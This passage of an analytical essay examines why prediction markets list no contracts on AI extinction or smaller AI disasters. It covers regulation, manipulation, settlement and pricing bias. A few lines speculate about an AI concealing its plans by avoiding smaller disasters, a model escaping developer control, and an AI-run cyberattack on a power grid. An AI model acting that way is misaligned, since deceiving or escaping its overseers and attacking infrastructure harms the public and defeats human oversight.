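The complaint that it is wrong to make money from somebody's death does not apply to an extinction contract, because only No holders would ever be paid. Traders could profit by reselling Yes shares during a panic, which is unattractive, but they would be profiting from fear rather than from anyone's death.

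The remaining objection is a feeling that some things should not be bet on. Tyler Austin Harper, an environmental studies professor, called the spread of gambling to events in which lives are at stake "Capital-E Evil", after Polymarket's users had bet on how many acres the California wildfires of January 2025 would burn. Moulton's anger had much to do with a particular missing person, whose family might see the odds. Extinction has no particular victim, but many people in September 2026 were frightened for themselves and their children, and they might have disliked watching strangers trade on it.

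### A motive to kill

Daschle gave the classic version of a more serious objection. "Most traders try to influence their investments," he told the Senate, and he asked how long it would be before someone who had bet on an assassination brought it about.

The motive this creates is stronger in a larger market. Someone who holds N Yes shares, bought at an average price of p, makes N(1 − p) if the event happens. Wyden used the example of a prime minister whose assassination trades at 5 cents. To make $1 million from the murder, the killer would need about 1.05 million shares, which would cost about $53,000. Other traders would have to put up the $1 million on the No side, and in a small market they wouldn't. One of PAM's sample screens showed Arafat's assassination at 23 cents with a volume of 2,333. If that meant shares, a killer who owned all of them would have made about $1,800.

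Trades on one leader reached $54 million, so the sums are no longer trivial. The killer could also be an official rather than a lone gunman. Senator Chris Murphy worried that officials in the White House Situation Room might think about their bets while discussing a strike. Such an official would take no physical risk and would only need to nudge a decision already under consideration. This is a strong argument against contracts on air strikes and a reasonable one for Kalshi's death clause.

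The argument that someone might cause a disaster to profit from a contract on it fails completely for extinction, because the winnings would be worthless. It could hold for a smaller AI disaster, since the person who caused it could live to collect.

### Trading on secrets

Critics also complain that people with secret information can take money from those without it, which seems to be happening already. Bubblemaps, a firm that analyses blockchain records, flagged several new accounts that together made about $1 million by betting on American strikes against Iran shortly before the strikes began. CNN reported on a Polymarket trader who had made nearly $1 million since 2024 from bets on American and Israeli military action, winning 93% of their five-figure bets. In April Polymarket hired the analytics firm Chainalysis to build a tool for spotting such patterns, according to Bloomberg Government's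 *Polymarket Adds New Detection Tools After Insider Bet Backlash* (2026).

Insiders at AI companies could use what they know to trade an extinction contract. Wyden's reply about terrorism applies here too, that a person who knows of a danger to the public should report it rather than quietly buy shares. But to profit, these insiders would have to sell their shares before the extinction, and other traders might not be frightened enough to pay more for them. Someone who knows the date of an air strike can simply hold shares for a few days and collect a dollar for each.

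An extinction contract is therefore easier to defend on every count than the war contracts that Polymarket lists every week, but the public may not see it that way. In 2003 nobody waited to hear Hanson's arguments, and Wyden said openly that such arguments were beside the point. An exchange that fears a scandal has to guess how the contract will look in a headline, and "bets on human extinction" would probably look worse than "bets on a ceasefire".

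### What Polymarket puts up with

Polymarket doesn't seem especially afraid of bad publicity, which is a problem for this explanation. Moulton was not impressed by its apology over the pilots, and pointed out that it still had more than 200 contracts on the war. In the week ending 1 March, its customers bet more than $425 million on geopolitics, nearly three times as much as the week before.

Coplan has defended the war contracts, although he admitted at a conference in March that they had brought "more money, more problems". He said people in the Middle East had told him they looked at Polymarket to decide whether to sleep near the bomb shelter. The company has long said that such contracts give "answers" to people caught up in events, and it stresses that it charges no fees on them, as White reports. If it charges no fees, it tolerates the criticism more to gain customers and attention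 than to earn direct income. An extinction contract might also attract plenty of attention.

Polymarket even has a contract on whether Jesus Christ will return before 2027, which OutKick found priced at 4%. That price may reflect interest rates more than belief. Polymarket lists the contract even though some people surely find it offensive and a Yes holder might have trouble collecting. This may be because most people take it as a joke, whereas after September 2026 not many would have taken a contract on AI killing everyone that way.

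Fear of scandal also does little to explain why Polymarket listed no market on AI extinction before March 2026. It had let nuclear contracts run for years without much fuss, so it could presumably have run one on AI extinction too. This explanation is more plausible for the months since, when Polymarket has removed one contract, apologised for another and sought approval for its American brokerage while senators were calling for bans. By the time of the September panic, the company had much more to lose than in 2023.

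Even then, Polymarket has usually listed a contract first and removed it after complaints. If it had done the same with a contract on extinction, there would probably be angry posts and news stories about the removal, as there are for the nuclear contract. For fear to have kept extinction contracts off the site altogether, someone at Polymarket must have foreseen the reaction and said no in advance. That is possible, because the company does have some way of stopping contracts before they open. When it apologised for the contract on the pilots, it said it was investigating how it had "slipped through our internal safeguards". It has not said whether those safeguards have ever stopped a contract on AI.

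## AI disasters short of extinction as a test of the four explanations

Polymarket is unlikely to publish a list of the contracts its staff have rejected, but AI disaster contracts offer another way to judge the four explanations. These are event contracts on harm from AI that leaves traders and the exchange in existence. They share many of the awkward features of extinction contracts, but they can pay their winners. If an AI error killed 1,000 people, holders of Yes shares could still collect and spend their winnings.

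If the only obstacle to an extinction contract is that nobody could collect the winnings, Kalshi and Polymarket should list many contracts on lesser AI disasters. If the obstacle is US law, Kalshi should list contracts on AI accidents but not on AI-assisted attacks, and Polymarket's international platform should list both. If exchanges fear a scandal, they should avoid contracts on deaths and be more willing to list ones on harm to property or investors. If the only obstacle is low demand, the exchanges should still list a few contracts that attract little trading, like the one on GPT-5.5.

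### What the exchanges list

Natural disasters are a useful comparison because they kill people but leave most traders alive. Jamie Pietruska reports in the magazine Aeon that Kalshi and Polymarket offer dozens of contracts on them, including whether a Category 5 hurricane will hit the United States before 2027. The Los Angeles wildfires that people bet on killed 31 people directly and at least 409 indirectly. The exchanges will therefore list disasters, but the hurricane contract can be settled without counting deaths because a hurricane's category depends on its wind speed.

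Contracts on AI doing harm are much harder to find. On 27 April 2026, Struct showed $563 million in trades on all the Polymarket contracts tagged "AI". The 24 busiest at the time were mostly about the best model or the world's most valuable company, and none was about anyone getting hurt. The top 24 in Struct's *Openai Markets* covered Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, but no accidents or attacks. The closest to a contract on harm was one on whether the United States would enact an AI safety bill before 2027, priced at 27 or 28 cents.

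Neither exchange shows any sign of a contract, past or present, on AI-caused deaths, loss of control of a model, an AI-run attack or an emergency shutdown. The evidence that no such contract exists is weaker than it is for extinction, because these contracts could go by many names and one with little trading would appear far down these lists.

A stock market crash is the closest thing to an AI disaster that people can bet on. Polymarket's contract on the AI bubble bursting pays Yes only if three conditions on a list are met within a set time. One condition on the list is that shares in Super Micro Computer, which makes servers, close 50% below their all-time high. Press reports of a downturn aren't enough on their own. Polymarket's staff can evidently define a vague fear about AI in measurable terms when the harm is to shareholders.

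Manifold users have written many questions about deadlier events, but few people trade them. *Will AI be blamed for ≥1,000 deaths by end of 2035?* stood at 73% with six traders. *Will AI be directly responsible for causing an accident*, which covers an accident that kills at least 500 people before 2028, stood at 21%, also with six traders.

### Four possible contracts

The four contracts below cover an accident, two kinds of attack and a government's response to danger. The last one involves a training run, the long computation that produces a new AI model.

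| Contract | Could it pay? | Would the CFTC's test catch it? | Could someone profit by causing it? | Could a neutral source settle it? | Would it trade? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI accident kills 1,000 people | Yes | Probably not, if the terms exclude attacks | Possibly, through sabotage by an insider | Only if an official body investigates the cause | A little, and more after an accident |
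| Terrorists start a pandemic with AI help | Yes, unless the pandemic closes the exchange | Yes | Yes | Doubtful, since both the origin and the AI's role need proof | Probably, during a scare |
| An AI-run cyberattack cuts New York's electricity for a day | Yes | Almost certainly | Yes | Yes for the blackout, perhaps not for the AI's role | Probably |
| A government orders a company to halt a training run | Yes | No | Perhaps, by faking a danger | Yes, from the published order | A little, like other contracts on AI policy |

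The CFTC has already considered a contract much like the blackout contract. Its June proposal gives the example of a contract on whether a cyberattack will shut down electricity transmission in New York for more than 24 hours in 2026. The contract settles as Yes only if the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps defend American networks, attributes the attack to a state-sponsored or politically motivated actor. The CFTC says this contract involves terrorism, even though the same proposal limits terrorism to events outside the United States. This makes little practical difference, because such an attack would be a crime anyway.

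An AI system that attacked the grid on its own initiative would not fit the example, because it would have no sponsor and presumably no political motive. As with extinction, a lawyer could argue that no crime had occurred. But to rely on that argument, the exchange would have to exclude every attack that a person had ordered, which seems much more likely than an attack by an AI acting on its own.

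The exchange might instead offer a contract on New York losing power for a day for any reason. Under the June proposal, though, if terrorism, war or assassination could cause a contract to pay, the CFTC would treat the contract as involving that activity unless the terms exclude it. A contract on whether Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan leader, is out of office by a certain date would therefore involve assassination, unless it paid only if he lost an election, resigned, left by negotiation or died naturally.

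This approach would also affect the accident contract, which would have to state that attacks don't count. It would apply to an extinction contract that paid whatever the cause, since the cause might be war. So such a contract gets less protection than its resemblance to the one on oil through the Strait of Hormuz suggests. The CFTC is not entirely consistent here, because war could stop the oil too. CoinLab's *CFTC finalizes public-interest test for prediction markets* (2026) describes the final rule's main test but doesn't mention neutral wording.

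An exchange could not make the pandemic contract acceptable by rewording it, because terrorism is part of the question. It could offer a contract on a natural pandemic, but that would exclude the case that people worried about AI want to know about.

The CFTC would presumably treat an order to halt a training run as harmless, even after a near-disaster, because it is an official decision, like tighter airport screening. Kalshi could therefore offer a bet on the government's reaction to an attack even when it could not offer one on the attack itself.

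### Making the disaster happen

Kalshi faced the problem of motive in July 2026 over a much milder disruption, flight cancellations. Regulators had approved its contracts on them, but people on social media warned that bettors might shut down an airport to win. Kalshi shelved the plan, then went ahead with a narrower contract on whether more than half the flights into New York's John F. Kennedy airport would be cancelled on 22 and 23 October, according to Fortune (2026).

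Fortune reported that Kalshi's spokesperson said the contracts would help conference organisers and others who lose money when flights don't run, which is a reasonable defence. A blackout contract would similarly help a restaurant with a freezer full of food, because it would pay out when its owner needed the money, unlike a Yes share on extinction.

A contract on an AI-assisted cyberattack would also reward the attacker, as a contract on an assassination would reward the killer. If AI makes hacking cheap, the winnings could cover the cost of the attack many times over. The warning about airports applies more strongly here.

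The CFTC is less concerned about contracts on totals. It says contracts on crime rates over a wide area and a long period can help insurers without rewarding any particular crime. An exchange might therefore find it easier to list a contract on a year's losses from cyberattacks than one on a single blackout. But the price of the cyberattack contract would be less informative about AI, because most of the losses might come from ordinary criminals.

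The main risk in a market on the government order is inside information. In April 2026 the CFTC charged a US service member with using confidential information about a military operation to trade contracts on Maduro. An official drafting an order to stop a training run, or an employee of the company that received it, could trade on confidential information in a similar way.

### Proving that AI was the cause

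A blackout or a death toll is fairly easy to confirm, but AI's role may not be. Suppose a hospital's AI system recommends fatal doses for hundreds of patients, and a doctor approves each one. The manufacturer might blame the doctors, the doctors might blame the hospital's training, and a court might blame all three. A trader who bet Yes would say AI killed the patients.

Manifold's users have tried several wordings to avoid this problem, all with drawbacks. Manifold's *Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage* requires AI to be the "primary cause" and suggests asking who is legally or morally at fault. That guidance is sensible for a discussion, but a contract must be settled by a certain date, and lawyers can argue about fault for years.

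Whether a disaster counts in Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* depends on how much the humans did. It counts if someone tells an AI to cause the disaster and leaves the planning to the AI. Using the AI as a research assistant seems not to be enough, so terrorists who only asked a chatbot for laboratory advice would probably not lead to a Yes. For harm from deepfakes, the question's author planned to cancel it if the case fell somewhere in between. An exchange could also refund everyone, but traders who had paid for protection against a disaster would be angry to get back only their stake.

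A strict definition can also exclude nearly everything. Manifold's *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause* counts an event that kills a million people, but not if the operators knew of the risk and ignored it. Since September 2026, few AI companies could plausibly say they had not been warned. Manifold's *What AI safety incidents will occur in 2025?* required incidents to be directly attributed to an AI system, and a trader objected, "No way this is going to resolve yes for anything".

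The question about 1,000 deaths by 2035 is more practical because it asks whether AI will be blamed. The evidence can be an official report, such as one from a regulator, court or accident investigator, or an article in a major news outlet that credibly reports such a finding. The person settling the question has to find a document, not work out what killed people. But newspapers can disagree, as they did about Zelenskyy's suit, so an exchange would do better to rely on a single official source.

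Otherwise the exchange's own staff would have to judge whether AI caused the deaths. According to Astral Codex Ten, Kalshi settles hard cases by having a staff member with good judgment decide. That may work for a dispute over a politician's wording, but deciding why 1,000 people died would be much harder.

### A draft contract

The National Transportation Safety Board investigates transport accidents in the United States and publishes reports that state a probable cause. A contract could use those reports as follows:

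> This contract pays $1 if, by 31 December 2032, the US National Transportation Safety Board publishes a final report on an accident whose statement of probable cause names an action or failure of a machine-learning system. The accident must have happened between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2030 and killed at least 50 people. Factors that the report lists only as contributing do not count, nor do accidents that it attributes to a deliberate act. If these conditions are not met, the contract pays nothing.

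The exchange would need to read one paragraph of one report. The clause on contributing factors deals with accidents in which AI was one of many things that went wrong, and the clause on deliberate acts should exclude terrorism. A major investigation often takes more than a year, so the two extra years give the board time to finish.

The contract still has weaknesses. The board might blame "the automated driving system" without saying whether it used machine learning, and traders could again dispute the outcome. The board's staff would know the answer before the public. Kalshi would probably object to the death count, given its policy on contracts directly tied to death, though the contract could use property damage instead. It also covers only transport, which is a small part of what people fear from AI.

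### What keeps each contract off the exchanges

The absence of the pandemic and blackout contracts from Kalshi is easy to explain. The CFTC would probably bar both, and Kalshi's own policy on death would by itself rule out a pandemic contract that settled on a death toll. Polymarket US faces the same legal risk.

The regulatory explanation doesn't apply directly to Polymarket's international platform, which lists war contracts that the CFTC would probably bar in the United States. Fear of scandal is the better explanation for that platform, at least since the company withdrew its nuclear contract in March 2026.

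The absence of an accident contract is harder to explain. Such a contract could pay out, and a careful lawyer could probably write it in a way the CFTC would allow. Polymarket already settles contracts on press reports, so the difficulty of proving that AI caused an accident wouldn't necessarily prevent a listing. Low demand may be the most important reason. Hurricanes come every year and traders can study official forecasts of them, but AI accidents have no season and no agency forecasts them. Exchanges do list other contracts that hardly anyone trades, though, so low demand is only a partial explanation. Perhaps nobody on the staff has thought the contract worth the work of writing its terms.

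A contract on an order to halt a training run would face few obstacles. It would settle on a public document, the event would involve no deaths, and the exchanges already offer contracts on AI legislation. Those contracts draw little trading, so if the exchanges don't list this one either, the likely reason is low demand or that they haven't thought of it.

The difficulty of collecting on a Yes share explains none of these four gaps. So even if someone found a way to pay the winners of an extinction contract, Kalshi would still have to consider legal concerns and its policy on death, and Polymarket would still have to consider press coverage.

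### From a thousand deaths to everyone

If exchanges did list AI disaster contracts, their prices would not be a reliable upper limit on the chance of extinction. A contract on 1,000 deaths could be priced below the chance of extinction, even though extinction would kill more than 1,000 people, because traders disregard outcomes in which money is useless.

Let s be the chance of a disaster that leaves people alive to collect, and x the chance that AI kills everyone with no smaller disaster first. A Yes share costs its price p in every outcome where money still matters, which has probability 1 − x, and returns a dollar with probability s. Ignoring interest, the break-even price is

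p = s / (1 − x)

If s is 10% and x is 20%, the price is 12.5 cents, well below both the 20% chance of extinction and the 30% chance of a disaster of either kind. Traders who expected AI to kill everyone without warning would pay very little for the contract.

Another approach is to compare prices for disasters of different sizes and extend the trend. Manifold's traders gave a 73% chance that people would blame AI for at least 1,000 deaths by the end of 2035. In the question on rogue AI, they gave a 10% chance of at least a million deaths by about the same date. If the probability keeps falling at that rate with each tenfold increase in deaths, the chance of eight billion deaths is

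P(8 billion) = P(1 million) × [P(1 million) / P(1,000)]^1.3

The exponent is 1.3 because going from a million deaths to eight billion is about 1.3 times as far, counted in tenfold steps, as going from a thousand to a million. The answer depends heavily on the price for a million deaths:

| Chance of a million deaths | Implied chance of extinction |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.15% |
| 10% | 0.75% |
| 20% | 3.7% |

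The middle figure comes from eight people betting site currency, and doubling it from 10% to 20% makes the estimate about five times as high. The two questions also count different deaths, since the one on 1,000 includes suicides and deaths from misuse, while the one on a million excludes deaths that result from human decisions.

The three traders on the question about thousands of deaths or billions in damage put a 64% chance on the lowest bracket, under 100 deaths or $100 million in damage. But the expected toll shown on the page was 142,000 deaths or $142 billion, nearly all of it from a 5% chance of the top bracket.

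Better prices would make the arithmetic more reliable, but the trend across smaller disasters might not extend to extinction. Earthquakes of different sizes have similar causes, but a pile-up of self-driving cars has very little in common with an AI that sets out to kill everyone. A disaster that killed a million people might also frighten governments into stopping AI development, which would make extinction less likely. An AI that planned to kill everyone would have good reason to avoid smaller disasters that revealed its plan.

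A contract on a model escaping its developer's control would be closer to what people fear, and it could pay out without any deaths. But the developer might be the only one who knew about the escape, and could decide not to disclose it.

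## Whether a real-money price would tell us anything

If a developer kept quiet about a model that had escaped its control, some of its employees would still know. In a real-money market on such escapes, they could buy Yes shares, and everyone else would see the price rise. This is the main reason to think the public loses something when exchanges list no contracts on AI disasters. That argument depends on whether the good record of market prices on elections and interest rates would extend to events that are rare, distant and possibly final.

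### What money adds to a forecast

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that a price can combine knowledge that no single person has. If a tin mine fails, the price of tin rises and manufacturers use less of it, though few have heard of the mine. A prediction market applies the same idea to a yes-or-no question. A nurse, a lobbyist and a chip designer might each know something relevant, and the price moves when any of them trades.

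Another argument is that money makes people careful. Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues (2004), in *Prediction Markets*, cite Robin Hanson for the common view that markets beat pundits because traders have to "put their money where their mouth is". A podcast guest who puts the chance of a catastrophe at 20% loses nothing if the figure is absurd, whereas a trader has a reason to check it before betting, and not to bet if they know nothing about the subject.

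These arguments persuaded many economists. In 2008, 22 prominent social scientists, four of them Nobel laureates in economics, published "The Promise of Prediction Markets", with Kenneth Arrow as first author. They wanted the United States to relax the rules that had kept such markets small (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, *Makers and Takers*, 2026).

A market would also give the public a single figure that changes with the news. Free estimates already exist, such as the 10% or 20% that AI researchers often give for extinction and the 10% that Manifold's traders gave for a rogue AI killing at least a million people by about 2035. But a researcher may repeat the same number for years, so nobody can tell from it whether last week's model release raised or lowered the risk.

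Leaving a contract unlisted can also deprive people of a way to hedge. Suppose a company is building a data centre for one large training run and would lose $1 million if a government ordered the run stopped. If Yes shares on such an order cost 5 cents each, the company could buy a million for $50,000 and cover nearly all of the loss. Without the contract, it must find an insurer or bear the risk. Nobody could use an extinction contract as a hedge, so leaving it unlisted causes no similar loss.

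### Kalshi's record on interest rates and inflation

The most careful evidence for real-money prices comes from economics. *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets* (Diercks, Katz and Wright, 2026), a Federal Reserve working paper, compares Kalshi's prices with surveys of forecasters and with older financial markets. Kalshi offers separate contracts on whether the Fed's interest rate will be above 4%, above 4.25% and so on. If the first costs 40 cents and the second 22 cents, the difference implies an 18% chance that the rate will land between 4% and 4.25%. Repeating this for each adjacent pair of contracts gives a full set of probabilities for each day.

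About 150 days before a Fed meeting, forecasts from Kalshi's prices had roughly the same average error as those of the professionals the New York Fed surveys. On the day before every meeting since 2022, Kalshi's traders gave the highest probability to the outcome that occurred. Interest-rate futures did slightly worse, but only because of the September 2024 meeting, when Kalshi's traders correctly favoured a half-point cut over a quarter-point cut. A single meeting is weak evidence that Kalshi's prices are more accurate than futures.

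For headline inflation, the median forecast from Kalshi's prices missed by an average of 0.063 percentage points on the day of the release, compared with 0.081 for Bloomberg's survey of economists. That difference is statistically significant only at the loosest of the usual thresholds. The errors did not differ significantly for unemployment or for inflation excluding food and energy.

The prices had a clearer advantage in speed. Before the Fed's July 2025 meeting, the chance of an interest-rate cut implied by the prices rose to 25% after remarks by two Fed governors, then fell after a strong jobs report. The New York Fed's survey comes out about every six weeks, so it would have missed both changes. If a market on AI disasters worked as well, a reader could see within hours whether traders thought a worrying test result mattered.

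Kalshi's prices also contain some information about unusual outcomes. *The Shape of Macroeconomic Beliefs* (2026) sorted observations into three groups by how likely Kalshi's traders thought it was that a monthly inflation figure would exceed 0.4%. Among observations taken an hour before the release, the figure exceeded 0.4% in 57.7% of cases in the top group, 12.0% in the middle group and 7.7% in the bottom group. So traders could tell when an unusually high figure was more likely, at least an hour before the government published it.

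Diercks and colleagues are more cautious about extreme outcomes. The contracts furthest from the expected result trade so little that the last price may be days old, and when nobody traded a contract on a given day, they had to carry over the earlier price. Kalshi's traders also put much more weight than professional forecasters on the worst outcomes for 2025, such as inflation above 4% or a shrinking economy. The traders may have been more pessimistic, or they may have paid extra for protection. Diercks and colleagues suggest that demand for protection also affected one kind of option, whose price large investors pushed up to guard against high interest rates until it overstated the chance of high rates.

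That would be a problem for AI disaster contracts too, because the people who hedge with them distort the price. If the data-centre company put the chance of a government order at 10% and would value a dollar 1.5 times as much after an order as without one, a Yes share would be worth about 14 cents to it under the earlier pricing formula. A newspaper would presumably report that price as a 14% chance.

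*Prediction Without Markets* objects that advocates of prediction markets have mostly shown that the markets rank first among forecasting methods, without asking whether the lead is big enough to matter. Kalshi's lead over the Bloomberg survey in forecasting inflation is less than two-hundredths of a percentage point, which might matter to a bond trader but to hardly anyone else.

### Real money against play money

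If play money works as well as real money, Manifold already gives the public most of what Kalshi could offer. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues compared the two on 208 American football games in the autumn of 2003. TradeSports, an Irish exchange, took real money. NewsFutures gave its users site currency, and those with the most could spend it at monthly auctions on prizes worth a few hundred dollars. For each game, the researchers used the last price on each exchange before noon that day.

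The two markets were almost equally accurate. Favourites on TradeSports had an average price of 65.1 and won 65.9% of their games, while those on NewsFutures averaged 65.6 and won 66.8%. The average error was 0.439 for real money and 0.436 for play money, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The lead author worked for NewsFutures and had an interest in the result, but the prices were public and the outcomes were not in dispute.

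The researchers guessed that two effects had cancelled out. Real money gives people more reason to look for information, but it also gives more influence to people who are rich for reasons other than forecasting well, such as an inheritance. On NewsFutures, users could get rich only by being right repeatedly. Some had built up 20,000 times their starting allowance, which gave their opinions a lot of weight.

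Football is an easy case for play money because newspapers print nearly everything worth knowing about the teams. *Crowds Believe in You* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) cites later research in which real money did improve accuracy for events other than sport. That fits the theory, since a reward for seeking out information matters more when the information is hard to find.

Their own study of Manifold found that prices were less accurate when one person had most of the information. In markets on outside events, such as elections and product launches, final prices were off by an average of 0.9 percentage points. But in 6,150 markets where users asked about their own plans, such as going to the gym three times that week, the event happened 4.4 points less often than the final prices implied. Other traders did not know enough to correct the price. Much of the correction came late, from the users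 who had made the plans. Their orders supplied 38% of the movement towards the right answer, compared with 9% for the creators of markets on outside events.

AI companies know about their own accidents and near-accidents before anyone else does. Play money gives their researchers little reason to reveal a danger, but $50,000 might tempt one to. This is probably the most important advantage of real money in markets on AI disasters. But it would also mean paying people to break their employment contracts and perhaps the law. The CFTC, for example, charged a service member over the Maduro trades.

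### How long a false price lasts

A market price is less informative if someone can manipulate it cheaply. The usual response to this concern is that when a manipulator pushes the price away from the truth, other traders can profit by pushing it back. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, tested this on 817 Manifold markets, which they randomly divided into three groups. Between December 2023 and April 2024, they bought Yes shares in one group until the price rose by 5 percentage points, bought No shares in another until it fell by 5, and left the third alone. Because the groups were random, later differences between their average prices can be attributed to these trades.

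| Time since the trades | Gap between the raised and lowered groups |
|---|---|
| At once | 10 points |
| 7 days | 7.5 points |
| 30 days | 6.9 points |
| 60 days | 5.6 points |

Other traders corrected some of the distortion, but more than half of it remained after two months. In markets with an above-median number of traders, a third of the distortion disappeared within a week, compared with 17% in the rest. Markets whose question also appeared on Metaculus, a forecasting site without betting, seemed to recover about twice as fast as others, although this difference could be due to chance. Rasooly and Rozzi explain that traders with no other source of information treat the price itself as evidence, so those who might have corrected a false price partly believe it instead.

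Real money did not remove the effect. Manifold briefly ran markets in a currency that users could exchange for dollars, and the researchers moved 110 of these markets 4 points up or down, at an average cost of $15.72. The resulting 8-point gap narrowed over the next six days but did not close. It may have narrowed faster than in the play-money markets, but the real-money markets also tended to be busier, and the sample was small.

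A few dollars would not move a popular contract on Kalshi, and nobody has run this experiment on one. But an extinction contract would have most of the features that make a false price last. It would probably have few traders, and they would have no poll or official forecast to check the price against. The main experiment left out markets that settled after 2025 because they are less typical of other platforms, but the researchers thought very long-run markets might be relatively easy to manipulate. A campaigner could raise the price to frighten legislators, or an AI company could lower it to reassure them. To bring a raised price back down, other people would have to lock up money in No shares for years.

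### Cheap contracts

Most people who fear AI disasters don't think one is likely in any given year. A contract on such a disaster would therefore often trade at a few cents, and prices that low are the least reliable on these exchanges.

Bürgi and colleagues collected prices for 46,282 Kalshi contracts from 2021 to April 2025, going back up to ten days before each one closed. Counting both sides of every trade gave them 313,972 prices. The prices were generally good forecasts and improved as the closing date approached. But people who bought contracts for 10 cents or less lost more than 60% of their money on average. The tendency to overpay for unlikely winners is called the favourite-longshot bias, and researchers who study horse racing have known about it since the 1940s.

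A small error in probability can cause a large loss. If contracts priced at 5 cents pay out 3% of the time, the price is only two percentage points too high, but buyers lose 40% of their stake on average. A two-point error that would hardly matter for an election can make up most of the estimated probability of a catastrophe.

To explain the losses, Bürgi and colleagues built a model in which traders' beliefs lean slightly towards 50%. With their preferred setting, the average belief is

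average belief = true probability + 0.09 × (50% − true probability)

When the true probability is 40%, the average belief is 40.9%. When it is 1%, the average belief is 5.4%, and when it is 0.1%, the average belief is 4.6%. The last two figures are less reliable because the researchers fitted the model to price bands ten cents wide, which is too coarse to distinguish such small probabilities. Still, they show how a bias too small to notice in an election could hide a tenfold difference in the chance of a disaster.

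With eight billion people alive, a 1% chance of extinction means 80 million expected deaths and a 0.1% chance means 8 million. A government might reasonably spend very different sums on the two. Yet all the Kalshi trades in the study were at whole cents, with a minimum of 1 cent, so a trader could not express a probability of 0.1%. Polymarket quotes some prices in tenths of a cent, but the added precision doesn't give traders a reason to correct the price. A trader who thought a 1-cent Yes share was worth a tenth of a cent would expect to make only about nine-tenths of a cent per share by betting against it, perhaps after waiting for years.

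The measured size of the bias depends heavily on how researchers count. *The microstructure of wealth transfer in prediction markets*, by a researcher who posts as jonbecker, analysed 72.1 million Kalshi trades and found that contracts trading at 5 cents paid out 4.18% of the time, a much milder error. Yes shares at 1 cent lost 41% of their cost on average, so they must have paid out about 0.6% of the time. These losses are probably smaller than the 60% loss because the paper counts every trade, so busy contracts dominate, instead of taking one price a day from each contract.

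On Polymarket, the weighting method can even determine whether buyers of cheap contracts show a loss or a gain. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) uses 588 million trades from November 2022 to March 2026. Buyers of shares priced below 10 cents lost 19.3 cents per dollar spent, although the margin of error included zero loss. When each contract counted equally, the loss was 6.3 cents. But when contracts on the same question were grouped and each question counted equally, buyers gained 4.1 cents. Cheap contracts on politics and cryptocurrency lost money whether weighted by contract or by dollar, while those on sport made money.

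A reader who sees a disaster contract at 5 cents might hope to correct for the bias, but these studies don't agree on how much to subtract. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, shows that the correction also depends on the subject and the time left. Le worked with log-odds, the logarithm of a probability divided by its complement, and fitted this equation to trades on Kalshi and Polymarket:

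log-odds of the event = a + b × log-odds of the price

Suppose the log odds of an event equal a plus b times the log odds implied by its contract's price. If a is 0 and b is 1, the price is a correct probability. If a is 0 and b is above 1, prices are too close to 50%, so contracts below 50 cents are overpriced and those above 50 cents are underpriced. On Kalshi, b averaged 0.99 in the last hour before a contract closed and 1.32 when more than a month remained. For political contracts with more than a month to go, it was 1.73. At that value, if a is 0, a 10-cent price would correspond to a probability of about 2%.

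Even this may not help with extinction, because Le left out all trades below 5 cents and above 95. The correction also varies within a subject. Moshrefi (2026), in *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays*, found that Kalshi's sports prices were almost perfectly calibrated in the middle of a contract's life but badly miscalibrated in the last ten minutes. *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026) warns that combining distant and near-term prices can hide opposite errors.

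Whelan predicts in *Presentation on Prediction Markets and their Future* that these biases will shrink, and Kalshi's data for early 2025 show some sign of it. As more professionals learn that cheap contracts are bad value, more of them will sell them. But they can learn this only because thousands of cheap contracts close every month and most pay nothing.

### Learning from an event that happens once

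A market's price is an average of its traders' beliefs, but the kind of average depends on their attitudes to risk. *Price Interpretability of Prediction Markets* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2022) reviews and extends the theory. Under one standard assumption about those attitudes, the price is the arithmetic mean of the traders' beliefs, weighted by wealth. Under another, it settles at a normalized geometric mean, which multiplies beliefs together instead of adding them. If two equally rich traders put a risk at 50% and 1%, those same beliefs give a price of 25.5 cents under the first assumption and about 9 cents under the second.

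The economist Charles Manski worked out how far a market price can be from traders' average belief. In a simple model that Bürgi and colleagues summarise, traders don't mind risk and each bets everything on one side. A market price of p is then consistent with any average belief between p² and 2p − p². At a price of 10 cents, traders' average estimate of the chance could be anywhere between 1% and 19%.

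In markets on elections and interest rates, repetition helps correct this problem. Money and influence pass from traders who are often wrong to those who are often right, so over time the average shifts towards the views of better-informed traders. Outsiders can also count how many of the contracts that traded at 10 cents paid out, and adjust for any bias they find.

Settled contracts couldn't show whether a market had priced the risk of extinction correctly. If an exchange opened a new contract each January on whether AI would kill everyone that year, every contract that anyone lived to settle would settle as No, so only people who bet on survival would ever be paid. A forecaster who always answered 0% would have a perfect record, and one who answered 10% would look slightly worse each year, whatever the true risk had been. The people who bought Yes would gradually run out of money, which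 would push the price down further.

Even without that problem, it would take far too long to gather enough results. If the true chance were 1% a year, there would be about a 5% chance of getting through 300 years without the event, compared with about 74% if the true chance were 0.1% a year. A researcher would therefore need something like 300 one-year contracts, all paying nothing, to say with much confidence that 1% was too high. Kalshi can supply that many low-priced contracts in an afternoon only on subjects such as basketball and the temperature in Chicago.

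Careful traders would also pay nothing for a Yes share on extinction, because nobody could collect on it. Using real money makes this problem worse, if anything, since the more traders care about the payout, the less reason they have to buy Yes. A Manifold user who buys Yes may be doing it to record an honest opinion, and loses only site currency.

Little seems to be lost, then, by having no real-money price on extinction itself. A price on smaller AI disasters could be more useful, because they could happen more than once and would leave people able to collect. People disagree about whether the skill traders show on elections and interest rates carries over to events that are rare and years away. Those who think it does can point out that the incentives are the same and that Kalshi's inflation prices indicated which months were riskier. Skeptics can reply that inflation traders get a new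 official figure every month and can compare their forecasts with economists'. Dan Schwarz found that heavier trading makes long contracts more accurate, which gives some support to the first view, but AI disaster contracts might not be heavily traded.

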